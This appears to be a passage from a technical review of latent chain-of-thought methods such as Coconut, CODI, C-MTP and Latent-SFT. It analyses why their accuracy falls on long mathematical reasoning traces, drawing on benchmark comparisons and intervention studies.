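The problem about Bella's chocolates suggests a better test, because Qwen's full solution was long even though the problem needs only three equations. The same could be done for several thousand problems in GSM8k-Aug, which would give long traces for easy problems. A series of runs could then change one condition at a time:

| Run | Problems | Traces | Examples | What changes from the run before |
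|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GSM8k-Aug | GPT-4's equations | 381,000 | – |
| 2 | GSM8k-Aug | GPT-4's equations | 4,000 | amount of data |
| 3 | GSM8k-Aug | the model's own solutions, reduced to equations | 4,000 | origin of the traces |
| 4 | GSM8k-Aug | the model's own solutions in full | 4,000 | length |
| 5 | MATH | the model's own solutions in full | 4,000 | difficulty |

Each run would need its own CoT-SFT model, and each set of problems would need a model that answers directly. Runs 2 to 5 should use the same number of updates. If retained accuracy fell sharply between runs 3 and 4, the cause would be trace length. If most of the fall came between runs 1 and 2, the MATH result would be mainly due to a small dataset. Yerram and colleagues have in effect done the first and last runs.

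This design varies the number of words per calculation. A trace can also be long because the problem takes many steps, each of which depends on the one before. The state-tracking tasks in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* are a suitable test of this. They ask a model to follow a state through a series of updates. The model trains on series up to a certain length and is then tested on longer ones, up to 100 updates. The operations stay the same, so only the number of steps grows. The latent model in that paper did better on the longer series than a model that reasoned in text. Although it is not a continuous-CoT model like Coconut, its success shows that a latent method can handle a long chain of simple steps when each state has a target.

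For Coconut and CODI, the evidence on step count comes from short traces. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) checked how often the steps of the correct solution appear among the vocabulary tokens that best match the latents, counting only problems that GPT-2 had answered correctly. The share fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems for Coconut, and from 85% to 20% for CODI. The model therefore got many of the longer problems right without holding the solution in a form that this method can read.

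Accuracy also falls as the number of steps increases. In the experiment with unfamiliar templates, CODI and C-MTP-4 both did far worse on four-step problems than on two-step ones, even when the templates were familiar. Without CoT-SFT scores for the same splits, we can't tell how much of this decline is specific to latents.

### A second test with more data

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran Coconut and CODI as baselines for their own method in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on OpenR1-Math-220k, a public dataset of about 220,000 math problems with long solutions, and tested it on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Yerram and colleagues used the same model, but with perhaps a hundredth as many training examples.

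CoT-SFT, the written-reasoning baseline, scored 16.20%, CODI 7.70% and Coconut 5.20%, so CODI retained 48% of the baseline's accuracy and Coconut 32%. CODI's share is higher than in the other experiment only because the baseline is lower. CODI's score is close to the 7.9% to 9.9% that Yerram and colleagues measured. The CoT-SFT model scored lower than the original Llama model did in their test, possibly because of the training data or random sampling of the answers.

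CODI scored about 8% on MATH with each of two very different training sets. The extra data evidently did not fix its failure, which weakens the case that a small dataset was the main cause. The similar scores would make sense if Llama can solve about 8% of these problems whatever its latents contain, but neither group measured its accuracy when it answers directly.

The gap also remained when the models had many attempts at each problem. When Wang, Peng and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem, CoT-SFT produced at least one correct answer on 77.7% of problems, CODI on 38.7% and Coconut on 27.6%. They also tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. No model, including the one that wrote out its reasoning, averaged even one correct answer out of 30 on its first attempt, so these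 scores are too low to compare the methods.

### Traces of several thousand tokens

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SynAdapt*, tested the methods on much longer traces and included a model trained only on answers. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. The training problems came from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics. After fine-tuning on full traces, the model wrote an average of 701 tokens per problem on GSM8k, 3,694 on MATH-500 and about 16,000 on the two AIME papers. AMC 2023 is an easier contest than AIME. *SynAdapt* refers to Cheng and Van Durme's CCoT as CompressCoT.

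| Training | GSM8k | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 83.0 | 88.6 | 87.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 67.8 |
| Answers only | 87.1 | 74.8 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 47.0 |
| Coconut | 89.3 | 76.2 | 52.5 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 47.6 |
| CompressCoT | 88.2 | 75.0 | 52.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 46.5 |
| CODI | 87.2 | 72.4 | 50.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 45.9 |

The latent methods kept much of the accuracy of written reasoning, but so did the model trained only on answers. Coconut kept 86% on MATH-500 and 70% on average, about twice what Yerram and colleagues found for CODI on Llama. The answer-only model kept 84% and 69%. None of the three latent methods differs from it by more than the noise of the tests, so there is no sign that their latents did any useful reasoning.

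The high scores probably come from the text that all of these models still wrote, several hundred tokens per problem. On MATH-500, Coconut averaged 426 tokens and the answers-only model 479, enough for a short worked solution. The latents replaced the long deliberation that this type of model normally writes before its solution, but the models could still do some of their working as they wrote the answer.

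Wang, Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on two other models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The original 8B Llama model averaged 67.2% with about 8,000 tokens per problem, compared with 45.5% for Coconut and 38.3% for CODI. The original 1.5B Qwen model averaged 57.6%, compared with 39.6% for Coconut and 40.1% for CODI. These comparisons do not include an answers-only model, so they cannot show whether latents helped.

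The results for Coconut and CODI come from researchers proposing a competing method, and such baselines can be poorly tuned. For instance, Tan and colleagues' version of CODI scored 40 points below the official one on GSM8k. Still, researchers proposing a competing method had no obvious reason to make the answers-only model look this good, since their own method averaged only 50.3%, about three points higher.

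### Results that contradict the collapse

The strongest evidence that latents can work on long traces comes from Latent-SFT, a different method that supervises the latents directly. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*. An encoder reads the written trace segment by segment and, for each segment, produces a weight for every token in the vocabulary. The latent is the weighted average of all token embeddings, and the model learns to predict the weights. Deng, Pang and colleagues claim that Latent-SFT consistently beats fine-tuning on written traces across six mathematical benchmarks, including AIME 2024, with reasoning 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter.

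Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, report a narrower result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. On MATH-500, fine-tuning on written traces gave 67.40% accuracy with 2,662 tokens per problem, while Latent-SFT gave 64.85% with 1,070 latents. Latent-SFT therefore retained 96% of the accuracy of written reasoning on traces several times as long as those on which CODI and C-MTP failed, though this result does not support the claim that it is consistently better than written reasoning.

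Xie and colleagues also report scores after reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model that reasoned in text rose to 75.15%, while the model trained with Latent-GRPO, a version of this training for latent reasoning, reached 80.40%.

These results show that continuous CoT can handle long traces in some settings. They do not contradict the measurements on CODI and C-MTP, because the setups differ too much. The model has about five times as many parameters as the larger model Yerram and colleagues used, and its specialization in mathematics may help. Latent-SFT also compresses the reasoning by a factor of only 2.5, while CODI compressed it by a factor of 55 on Qwen, replacing 547 tokens with ten latents.

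Neither difference alone explains why Latent-SFT worked. C-MTP-2 compressed its traces by a factor of about 2 and still lost most of its accuracy, so mild compression is not enough at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Coconut and CODI did no better than direct answers on a 7B model, so a larger model is not enough for those two methods. Running C-MTP-2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same traces as Latent-SFT would show whether the larger model or the different latents made Latent-SFT work.

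## Finding out why accuracy falls

A latent model that scores 8% on competition mathematics may be building on early mistakes or running the wrong number of latents. Its vectors may also be poorly suited to exact calculation, or its answers may hardly depend on the latents. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the latents and seeing what happens to the answer. Nearly all such tests have used short problems and six to ten latents, so they identify possible causes of failure but rarely establish which of them lowered accuracy on long traces.

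### Mistakes that build up along the trace

C-MTP is trained with teacher forcing, so it builds on correct latents during training but on the model's own latents at inference. Once one of those is wrong, the model has to continue from an input unlike anything in its training data.

Because C-MTP's latents are readable, Yerram and colleagues could check whether each equation in the model's reasoning was arithmetically valid. They used only test problems that explicit CoT had answered correctly. The share of valid equations was high at the start of the trace and fell towards the end, with the largest fall at factor 4. Only longer problems have equations that late in the trace, so part of the fall may be due to those problems being harder.

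Many of the invalid equations look less like bad arithmetic than like typing errors. These come from a model trained on semi-natural traces:

| What the model produced | What it probably should have produced |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 = 99 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 3 × 2 = 6.67 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 6 × 55 = 330330 | 6 × 55 = 330 |
| 2525 − 9 = 16 | 25 − 9 = 16 |
| 24 × 45 = 108108 | 24 × 45 = 1080 |

Yerram and colleagues attribute the extra "9" and the extra ".67" to predicting two tokens at once. The other three errors look like the same fault. For instance, Llama's tokenizer splits 1080 into 108 and 0, and the model produced 108 twice.

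Independent sampling could cause this. The model receives each earlier span as an average, which may not show whether the equals sign has already appeared. Suppose the model gives equal probability to "=" followed by "9" and to "9" followed by a full stop. It samples the two tokens separately, so a quarter of the time it will draw "9" for both. Yerram and colleagues found that mistakes were especially common where a span boundary fell inside an expression, which fits this explanation.

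The check for valid equations doesn't catch steps that use the wrong operation. In the problem about Janet's eggs, the model computes 13 × 4 = 52 when it should compute 13 − 4. It continues with 52 − 16 = 36 and 36 × 2 = 72, but the correct answer is 18. Every equation is valid, so this solution would get a perfect score for validity.

In another example, Emma needs to make 72 videos in a month and has made 18, 21 and 15 in the first three weeks. The model calculates 72 − 18 − 21 as 45 instead of 33. It subtracts 15 correctly to get 30, but then makes a second mistake by adding this to 72, and ends with 102. The right answer is again 18, so the first mistake alone would have made the answer wrong.

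### How small error rates add up

A simple model shows why this matters more on long traces. Suppose a solution has n steps, each step is right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. The probability of a right answer is then:

P(correct) = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves 94% of three-step problems but only 55% of thirty-step problems. The table compares it with a model that gets each step right 95% of the time.

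| Steps | 98% per step | 95% per step | Second model's accuracy as a share of the first's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 86% | 91% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 73% |
| 30 | 55% | 21% | 39% |

If the first column represented CoT-SFT and the second a latent model, the last column would be retained accuracy. It falls from 91% to 39%, close to the measured drop between structured and realistic traces, so a difference of three points per step would be enough to produce a drop this large. These rates are only illustrative, because the experiments do not measure p for either kind of model.

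The formula assumes that p is the same at every step of every problem and that the steps succeed or fail independently. Mistakes are likely to cluster in hard problems. If half the problems had a success rate of 100% per step and the other half 96%, the average would still be 98%, but the model would solve 65% of thirty-step problems instead of 55%. The formula also leaves out recovery, which can happen when a long written solution includes a check that catches an earlier mistake.

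The experiment with unfamiliar templates gives a rough test of the formula. On familiar templates, C-MTP-4 solved 73% of two-step problems. If p were constant, it would have solved 63% of three-step problems and 54% of four-step problems, but it solved 56% and 33%. CODI fell further below the formula's predictions, solving 42% and 18% instead of 65% and 56%. Either each step was harder in the longer problems, or the models learned less from the separate training sets for those problems. CODI generates its own latents in training, so the mismatch caused by teacher forcing cannot explain its decline.

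Yerram and colleagues argue that small errors do less damage to reasoning in ordinary language than to a calculation, where one wrong number can spoil the whole result. On CommonsenseQA, C-MTP's accuracy stayed at about 70% however many tokens it merged. In one case, its reasoning repeats and jumbles words ("be be a sink") but still leads to the right option. Their explanation is plausible, but it is unproven without a score for the model answering directly, with no reasoning.

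On MATH, Yerram and colleagues saw the same pattern in C-MTP's long traces. The wording was usually right, but the model made arithmetic mistakes, dropped signs or numbers, and produced malformed expressions. They did not count these errors, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy the errors explain.

A better test would be to give the model the correct latents for the first part of a solution and let it finish alone. If accuracy rose steadily as the correct part grew longer, the model's own earlier mistakes would be the likely cause of the fall in accuracy. This test is possible with C-MTP but not with CODI, which has no correct latents. CODI did about as badly as C-MTP on MATH, so the mismatch from teacher forcing cannot be the only reason continuous CoT fails there.

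### Latents that undo a correct answer

CODI and Coconut always produce the number of latents the trainer chose. In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the last of these latents can turn a right answer into a wrong one. They made six trained models answer after different numbers of latents, up to each model's usual limit of six or ten.

To see what happens during reasoning, they used a symbolic version of Coconut on ProsQA and converted each latent into probabilities for the concepts in the puzzle. They distinguished three overlapping stages. In the first, frontier advancement, concepts further and further along the chain gain probability. In the second, candidate organization, few new concepts appear and the possible answers begin to dominate. In the last, answer revision, probability moves mainly between answers the model has already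 found.

Revision produced almost no net improvement. Once the correct answer had taken the lead, later latents continued to change the leading candidate, but the correction rate (16.1%) was only slightly higher than the reversal rate (15.6%).

On arithmetic, however, more latents improved accuracy on average. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent with a fixed number of latents and with the early stopping that Chen, Zhou and colleagues propose. The SIM-CoT models here are CODI models trained with the extra decoder.

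| Model | 4 latents | 5 latents | 6 latents | Early stopping, at most 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CODI | 36.6 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2, SIM-CoT | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 21.0 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama 1B, CODI | 48.0 | 54.7 | 55.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama 1B, SIM-CoT | 51.1 | 54.6 | 55.6 | 55.9 |

When every problem gets the same number of latents, all five models do best with the full six. The harm from later latents is therefore limited to individual problems, and giving every problem fewer would lower average accuracy. On SVAMP, which is easier, GPT-2 with SIM-CoT instead did better after four latents (41.3%) than after six (40.0%).

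The remedy is to predict whether further latents are worth running. Let G_t be the probability that the model answers correctly after t latents, and K the usual number of latents. The remaining progress is:

Ω_t = max(G_1, …, G_K) − max(G_1, …, G_t)

If Ω_t is zero, the model has already passed its best point. Calculating Ω_t requires the future latents and the right answer, so Chen, Zhou and colleagues train a small predictor to estimate it from the last three latents. The predictor uses the model's confidence, how much the model's prediction is changing, and a compressed copy of the latent. The estimate determines how many more latents to run. The language model needs no retraining, but each combination of model and task needs its own predictor.

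This cut the number of latents by 11% to 29%. Accuracy rose by 0 to 2.3 points on GSM8K and by up to 7.2 points on MultiArith, where GPT-2 with Coconut went from 71.7% to 78.9%. These MultiArith scores are consistent with a test of 180 problems, so the largest gain is about 13 problems.

Perfect stopping would help more, but not enormously. Chen, Zhou and colleagues used the known answers to stop the model at the best point on each GSM8K problem, while keeping the average at about four and a half latents. CODI then scored 47.0% on GPT-2 and 58.8% on Llama 1B, three to five points above its normal score. Some of that gain is luck, because checking several answers to the same problem against the key gives the model more chances to guess correctly.

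There is no similar study of long traces. The closest evidence is CODI's results on MATH with Qwen at three latent budgets. Even if the three models had solved entirely different problems, choosing the best budget for each problem would have given at most 40% accuracy, compared with 52.8% for CoT-SFT. So a poor choice among these three budgets cannot explain the whole gap. Much larger budgets are untested and risk the collapse seen in the SIM-CoT experiments.

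### What a vector can and cannot do in principle

Theoretical results for continuous CoT are more encouraging than its results on arithmetic. Yerram and colleagues cite three formal analyses as showing that it has advantages over explicit CoT in specific scenarios: *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), *A Formal Comparison Between Chain-of-Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025), and *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026). Superposition here means that one vector holds several candidates at once.

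A simplified graph search shows how that could help. Give each concept v in a puzzle its own vector u_v of length 1, with all these vectors at right angles to one another. Let R_t be the set of concepts that the model can reach from the starting point in at most t links, and let m be their number. A latent can represent the whole set as a scaled sum:

z_t = (1/√m) × Σ u_v, over all v in R_t

Suppose one forward pass can look up every link in the question and add each concept that follows from one already in the set. After d latents, the vector z_d then contains every concept within d links. To choose between two possible answers, the model compares z_d with each answer's vector, which gives 1/√m if the answer is in the set and zero if it isn't. The number of latents needed depends only on the distance to the answer, not on the number of branches. A model that writes one concept at a time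 has to pick the right branch immediately or use tokens exploring the wrong ones.

This argument has demanding assumptions. The vectors must have enough dimensions to keep the concepts apart, which is easy with 23 concepts and 768 dimensions. A pass must also follow all the links at once without adding much noise, and the signal for each concept weakens as the set grows. Most importantly, the argument shows that suitable weights could do the search, but not that training will produce them.

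Holding several candidates helps much less in exact calculation than in search, and can be useless or even cause errors. In Bella's problem, the first step gives 216 chocolates. A latent that mixed 216 with 206 would need to subtract 72 from both and keep 144 and 134 separate, and nothing later in the question would show which number was right. In a graph puzzle, wrong branches do little harm because the question names two possible answers and only one can be reached.

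Writing a number down also removes small errors. If the final hidden state is close enough to the one for 216, the model picks that token, and the next pass receives the exact embedding for 216. Coconut and CODI pass on the vector with any deviation still in it. If each pass made a deviation 10% larger, it would grow by a third over three passes and almost sevenfold over twenty. C-MTP avoids this problem because it builds its latents from chosen tokens, but it can still choose the wrong ones.

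Experiments give some support to both halves of this argument. On ProsQA, Chen, Zhou and colleagues replaced an early latent with the embedding of its most likely token. This considerably delayed progress towards the answer, while a random change of the same size did much less harm, so the model evidently benefited from keeping alternatives open. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested arithmetic problems and moved latents slightly towards a weighted average of token embeddings. GSM8K accuracy rose in every model they tested, but only by 0.6 to 1.0 points, so this kind of drift probably reduces accuracy only slightly on short problems.

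A fixed budget of latents also limits how many calculations can build on one another. Each forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so six latents allow only seven passes before the first answer token, while a written solution of 350 tokens allows fifty times as many. A problem with enough dependent steps must exceed what six latents can do. It is unclear whether MATH problems have that many steps, because adding latents did not raise accuracy on them.

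### Removing the latents

A model may also have learned to answer without using its latents, and the simplest test for this is to remove them. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, using GPT-2 models they had trained separately on ProsQA and on arithmetic. One comparison model went through Coconut's stages with learned pause tokens in place of latents. Another was a Coconut model that sometimes trained on examples from other stages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

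| Training | ProsQA | Without latents | GSM8K | Without latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut and CODI both lose a lot of accuracy on arithmetic without their latents, but neither needs them on ProsQA, the task on which Coconut seemed to search several paths at once.

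The size of the arithmetic loss is harder to interpret, because removing a model's latents also gives it an unfamiliar input. Coconut drops to 7.7%, about half of what GPT-2 scored in earlier experiments when researchers trained it to answer directly. Coconut's latents therefore probably contribute less than the 28 points it loses. The model with mixed stages improves without latents. Its training included some examples with a full written trace, so removing the latents may prompt it to write out its reasoning.

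Aswal and colleagues also tested whether latents can carry the answer from one problem to another. They ran the model on a problem, then on a second problem with a different answer, and finally on the second problem again with some of the internal vectors from the first run put back. They measured how far this restored the original output:

effect = 1 − D_restored / D_changed

D is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those of the first run. An effect of 1 means the original output has fully returned, and 0 means no change. On ProsQA, restoring the latents had almost no effect, while restoring the vectors at the question's positions had a large one. On arithmetic, restoring all the latents together had the strongest effect for both Coconut and CODI, even though the question text still came from the second problem. So the arithmetic latents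 hold much of what the model needs for its answer.

The tasks also differ in how the latents change. On ProsQA, the best prediction of a Coconut or CODI latent was usually a copy of the previous one. On arithmetic, the latents changed from step to step, and a small network could predict them much better than copying could.

Aswal and colleagues argue against classifying latents as either used or unused. They found the directions in which a small change to a latent affected the model's loss most, then amplified or removed the latent's component in those directions. On ProsQA, removing the component did not hurt Coconut's accuracy, but strongly amplifying it changed many more answers than amplifying random directions did. The latents could therefore influence the answer, although accuracy did not depend on that influence.

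Their results also weaken older evidence based on what latents appear to contain. The supposed signs of search in Coconut's latents appeared equally in the model with pause tokens, which never feeds a hidden state back as input. That model's positions also matched the intermediate results of arithmetic problems more often than CODI's latents did, even though it was much less accurate, so finding a number in a latent does not show that the model used it.

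### Changing the question or adding noise

A program can also change one link in a ProsQA puzzle so that the correct answer switches to the other option, and check the result. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) made 405 pairs of original and edited puzzles this way. They counted how often a model that had answered the original correctly gave the new correct answer to the edited one.

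GPT-2 with explicit CoT switched in 72.5% of these cases, Coconut in 16.6% and CODI in 3.8%. A model trained to answer directly almost never switched. Coconut nevertheless had the highest accuracy of the four on the original puzzles.

Jin and colleagues also tracked Coconut during training. Between epochs 11 and 20, as latents replaced more of the written steps, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of correct switches fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. When they kept the model in the earlier stage for six more epochs, the fall came six epochs later, so the change of stage seems to cause it. Changing the links had little effect on CODI at any point in training.

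On 345 examples, a late Coconut checkpoint scored 96.8% after edits to the puzzles that left the answer unchanged, but only 20.9% after edits that changed it, so confusion from the editing alone does not explain the low score. The model seems to have learned some pattern that usually identifies the right option without following the chain.

Next, they replaced all the latents with random noise of the same length. On ProsQA, this changed fewer and fewer answers as training went on. With Llama 1B and Coconut, the share fell from 4.75% at the first checkpoint with latents to zero at the last. However, testing only one kind of replacement can give a misleading result. For the final Llama CODI model, noise changed 1.4% of answers, but setting the latents to zero changed 36.9%.

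Jin and colleagues trained one Coconut model to choose between two answers to each GSM8K arithmetic problem and another to produce the number itself. As training continued, noise affected the first model less and the second model more. A model given two options may find the right one from its size or other clues. Producing the number leaves fewer shortcuts, so the second model may rely more on its latents.

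Jin and colleagues also cite *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) among studies in which most predictions did not change when researchers removed or disturbed the latents. The later results suggest that researchers should always report the task and answer format with such a finding, because a different task or format can reverse it.

### Evidence that latents can steer the answer

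Chang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, arguing that latents are faithful, compressed versions of written reasoning steps. They used Coconut and CODI to train models with three to eight billion parameters, larger than those in the other intervention studies.

Part of their evidence comes from a linear map that converts latents into the hidden states of a model working in text. The converted latents are much closer in direction to those hidden states than the originals are. The latents' most likely token also matches a token from the written step 38% of the time. These results are correlational, and the experiment doesn't include the pause-token comparison that produced similar patterns for Aswal and colleagues.

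The interventions are stronger evidence. Turning one early latent towards a chosen target changed 21.5% of answers, and changing it in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1%. Small edits to a single latent can therefore affect the result, but the second edit uses the correct answer, which would not be available in normal use.

Removing all the latents changed only 10.7% of answers, so most answers did not depend on them, at least in that test. This is consistent with the steering results, because an edited latent can push the model towards a different answer even when the model does not need that latent to reach its original one.

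Chang and colleagues also moved all the latents from one problem to another. This changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% when they moved written reasoning. They describe the result as the transfer of a reasoning plan, but it is weak evidence for a reusable plan.

Their edits improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points on arithmetic and everyday-knowledge questions. Each gain is small, but all are positive across three models and both training methods, so they are unlikely to be pure noise. The latents on these tasks probably contain something useful, but without a direct-answer baseline, we can't tell how much.

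### Matching causes to methods

The explanations apply differently to the two kinds of supervision, and few have any evidence from long traces.

| Possible cause | Direct supervision | Indirect supervision | Evidence on long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that build up | Strong fit, with visible examples in C-MTP | Possible, but without the teacher-forcing mismatch | Examples from C-MTP on MATH, without counts |
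| Wrong number of latents | Weak fit for C-MTP, which decides when to stop | Good fit for individual short problems | CODI on MATH with three budgets, no clear gain from more |
| Poor fit between vectors and exact calculation | Weak fit for C-MTP, stronger for CoLaR, which predicts a vector | Plausible for Coconut and CODI | No direct test |
| Answers that ignore the latents | No removal test for C-MTP or CoLaR | Clear on ProsQA, partial on arithmetic | Only comparisons with models trained on answers alone |

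For C-MTP, the first explanation is the best supported. In the examples about Janet and Emma, the wrong result follows directly from the mistakes in the latents, so the model was evidently using them. We don't know how often this happens on MATH, or whether it accounts for most of the drop in accuracy.

For Coconut and CODI, the most serious possibility on long traces is that the answer does not depend on the latents. That would explain why neither method beat the answers-only model in the 7B experiments, but the scores do not prove it, because latents can affect individual answers without raising the average score.

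Anyone investigating a failed run should begin by removing the latents and training a second model to answer directly. Both take little compute compared with the original run. If neither change lowers accuracy, the model has not yet learned to use the latents, so there is little point in looking for mistakes inside them or adjusting their number. If accuracy does fall, the next step is to record the answer after each latent, which shows whether the model reached the right answer and then lost it or never reached it.

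## Changing the method for longer traces

Researchers have tried to fix continuous CoT by keeping part of the reasoning as text, training latents with reinforcement learning, picking latents from a fixed vocabulary, or repeating a model's layers so that it needs fewer sequential steps. Most published results still come from traces no longer than a few hundred tokens.

### Keeping the numbers as text

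Vectors are poorly suited to exact calculation, so one option is to keep the calculations as text. Xie and colleagues argue that earlier methods wrongly treat every part of a trace as equally compressible. Their method, Selective Latent Thinking (SLT), writes out the parts that need precision and compresses the rest. In the semi-natural solution to Bella's problem, "Bella starts with" could be compressed into a latent, while "216" would ideally stay as text.

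SLT adds three small parts to the language model, which work together in a loop:

1. A one-layer decoder drafts up to five upcoming tokens from the main model's hidden state.
2. A gate scores each drafted token and accepts the longest opening run in which every score is above a threshold.
3. A compressor merges the accepted run into one latent, which the main model reads as its next input.
4. If the gate accepts nothing, the main model writes its next token as usual.

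Training has three stages. First, the compressor and the main model learn to continue a trace in which latents replace some of the text. Next, the decoder learns to match the main model's predictions, and the gate learns to recognize reliable drafts. A drafted token counts as reliable if the decoder's top choice is among the main model's top three and the main model's top choice is among the decoder's top three. The last stage uses reinforcement learning, and the reward for a correct answer shrinks with every token of written reasoning.

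To test whether numbers need special treatment, Xie and colleagues applied the same compressor to Qwen3-4B in two ways. On GSM-Hard, the model scored 54.7% with full written reasoning. Compressing random spans of two to five tokens cut this to 17.3%, while compressing everything except the numbers gave 51.8%. Part of the difference between the two compressed scores comes from milder compression. GSM-Hard solutions are full of numbers, so leaving them uncompressed kept about 80% of the trace's length, compared with about 30% for random spans.

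The table shows average accuracy on GSM8k, GSM-Hard, SVAMP and MultiArith after training on semi-natural traces. TokenSkip, a competing method, shortens written reasoning by leaving out less informative tokens.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B: length | Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B: length | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0 | 27.65 | 0 | 54.71 |
| Explicit CoT | 62 | 56.87 | 70 | 79.15 |
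| TokenSkip | – | – | 40 | 73.47 |
| SLT before reinforcement learning | 25 | 52.02 | 34 | 66.19 |
| SLT | 26 | 54.07 | 33 | 72.73 |

On Llama, SLT shortened the reasoning by 58.4% and lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points. The loss was larger on GSM8k, where accuracy fell from 53.49% to 46.47%. That is no better than the 47.82% that Yerram and colleagues measured for CODI with only six latents, on the same kind of traces and a Llama model of the same size. Xie and colleagues left CODI out of this comparison.

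On Qwen, SLT lost 6.4 points and did about as well as TokenSkip, which uses no latents. SLT's reasoning was seven tokens shorter, but that may overstate the reduction in computation. The lengths are described as reasoning tokens only, so they may leave out the latents, each of which takes another forward pass.

SLT also gives up the largest speedups. If 30% of a 350-token trace had to stay as text and each latent replaced five of the other tokens, the model would still need 105 + 49 = 154 steps, compared with ten for CODI. *ThinkRouter* (2026) applies a similar idea at inference, switching between text and latents based on the model's confidence.

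Mixing text and latents may make the model forget less. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original Llama model scored 46.07%, SLT scored 42.26%, and CoLaR scored 25.44%, about the same as guessing. Xie and colleagues attribute SLT's smaller drop to the text it still writes, which keeps training the model to predict ordinary tokens. They did not test a model fine-tuned on ordinary written traces, so it is unclear how much of the forgetting the latents cause.

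### What happens when only accuracy counts

Xie and colleagues also added a gate to Latent-SFT, which builds latents as weighted averages of token embeddings. At each step, the model either writes one token or produces a latent that stands for two or three tokens. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct this way on structured traces and then applied reinforcement learning with two different rewards.

When the reward depended only on the answer, the model went back to text and wrote 83% of its reasoning steps as tokens. The other run also penalized the model whenever its share of latents fell below a target. That model kept 67% of its steps as latents and used about half as many steps as the first. It scored 77.07% on GSM8k, compared with 77.32% for the first.

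Xie and colleagues' explanation is that a written step is never less expressive than the latent that replaces it, so the easiest way to raise accuracy is to stop compressing. The constrained model also came to compress less, though the shift was smaller. Its share of latents standing for three tokens fell from 44.5% to 9.0% in the second phase of training, while the share standing for two nearly doubled. Latents could match text here, but the model kept using them only because training penalized writing.

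### Reinforcement learning on latents

C-MTP and CoLaR train the model on correct latents, but at inference the model has to use latents it generated itself. Reinforcement learning can address this mismatch by training the model on its own latents. It can also adjust the number of latents to the problem.

This kind of training compares several attempts at the same question, so the attempts have to differ. Coconut and CODI always produce the same latents for a given question, and only the wording of the answer can vary. CoLaR samples each latent from a distribution, so every attempt follows a different chain. Training also needs the distribution to give each sampled latent a probability density, because it raises that density for latents that led to correct answers.

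Tan and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model makes a group of attempts, each of which gets a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then computes an advantage for attempt i:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the latents and answer tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

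CoLaR also divides each attempt's advantage by its length, so a correct attempt with ten positions receives about 0.17 per position, while one with fifty receives about 0.03. This favours short correct solutions. Early in training, the chains grew longer and accuracy rose quickly. Later, the chains shrank and accuracy rose more slowly.

The results on MATH, with CoLaR at a compression factor of 2, were as follows:

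| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: steps | Accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct: steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CoT | 209 | 23.5 | 210 | 9.71 |
| CoLaR, supervised stage only | 57 | 8.94 | 83 | 5.28 |
| CoLaR with GRPO | 10 | 14.3 | 16 | 7.08 |
| CoLaR with GRPO, advantage not divided by length | 128 | 13.8 | 128 | 0.00 |

The abstract of the CoLaR paper reports an accuracy gain of up to 5.4 points and a chain 82.8% shorter, both relative to CoLaR's own supervised stage. The Qwen version is still nine points less accurate than explicit CoT, reaching 61% of its accuracy with about a twentieth of the steps.

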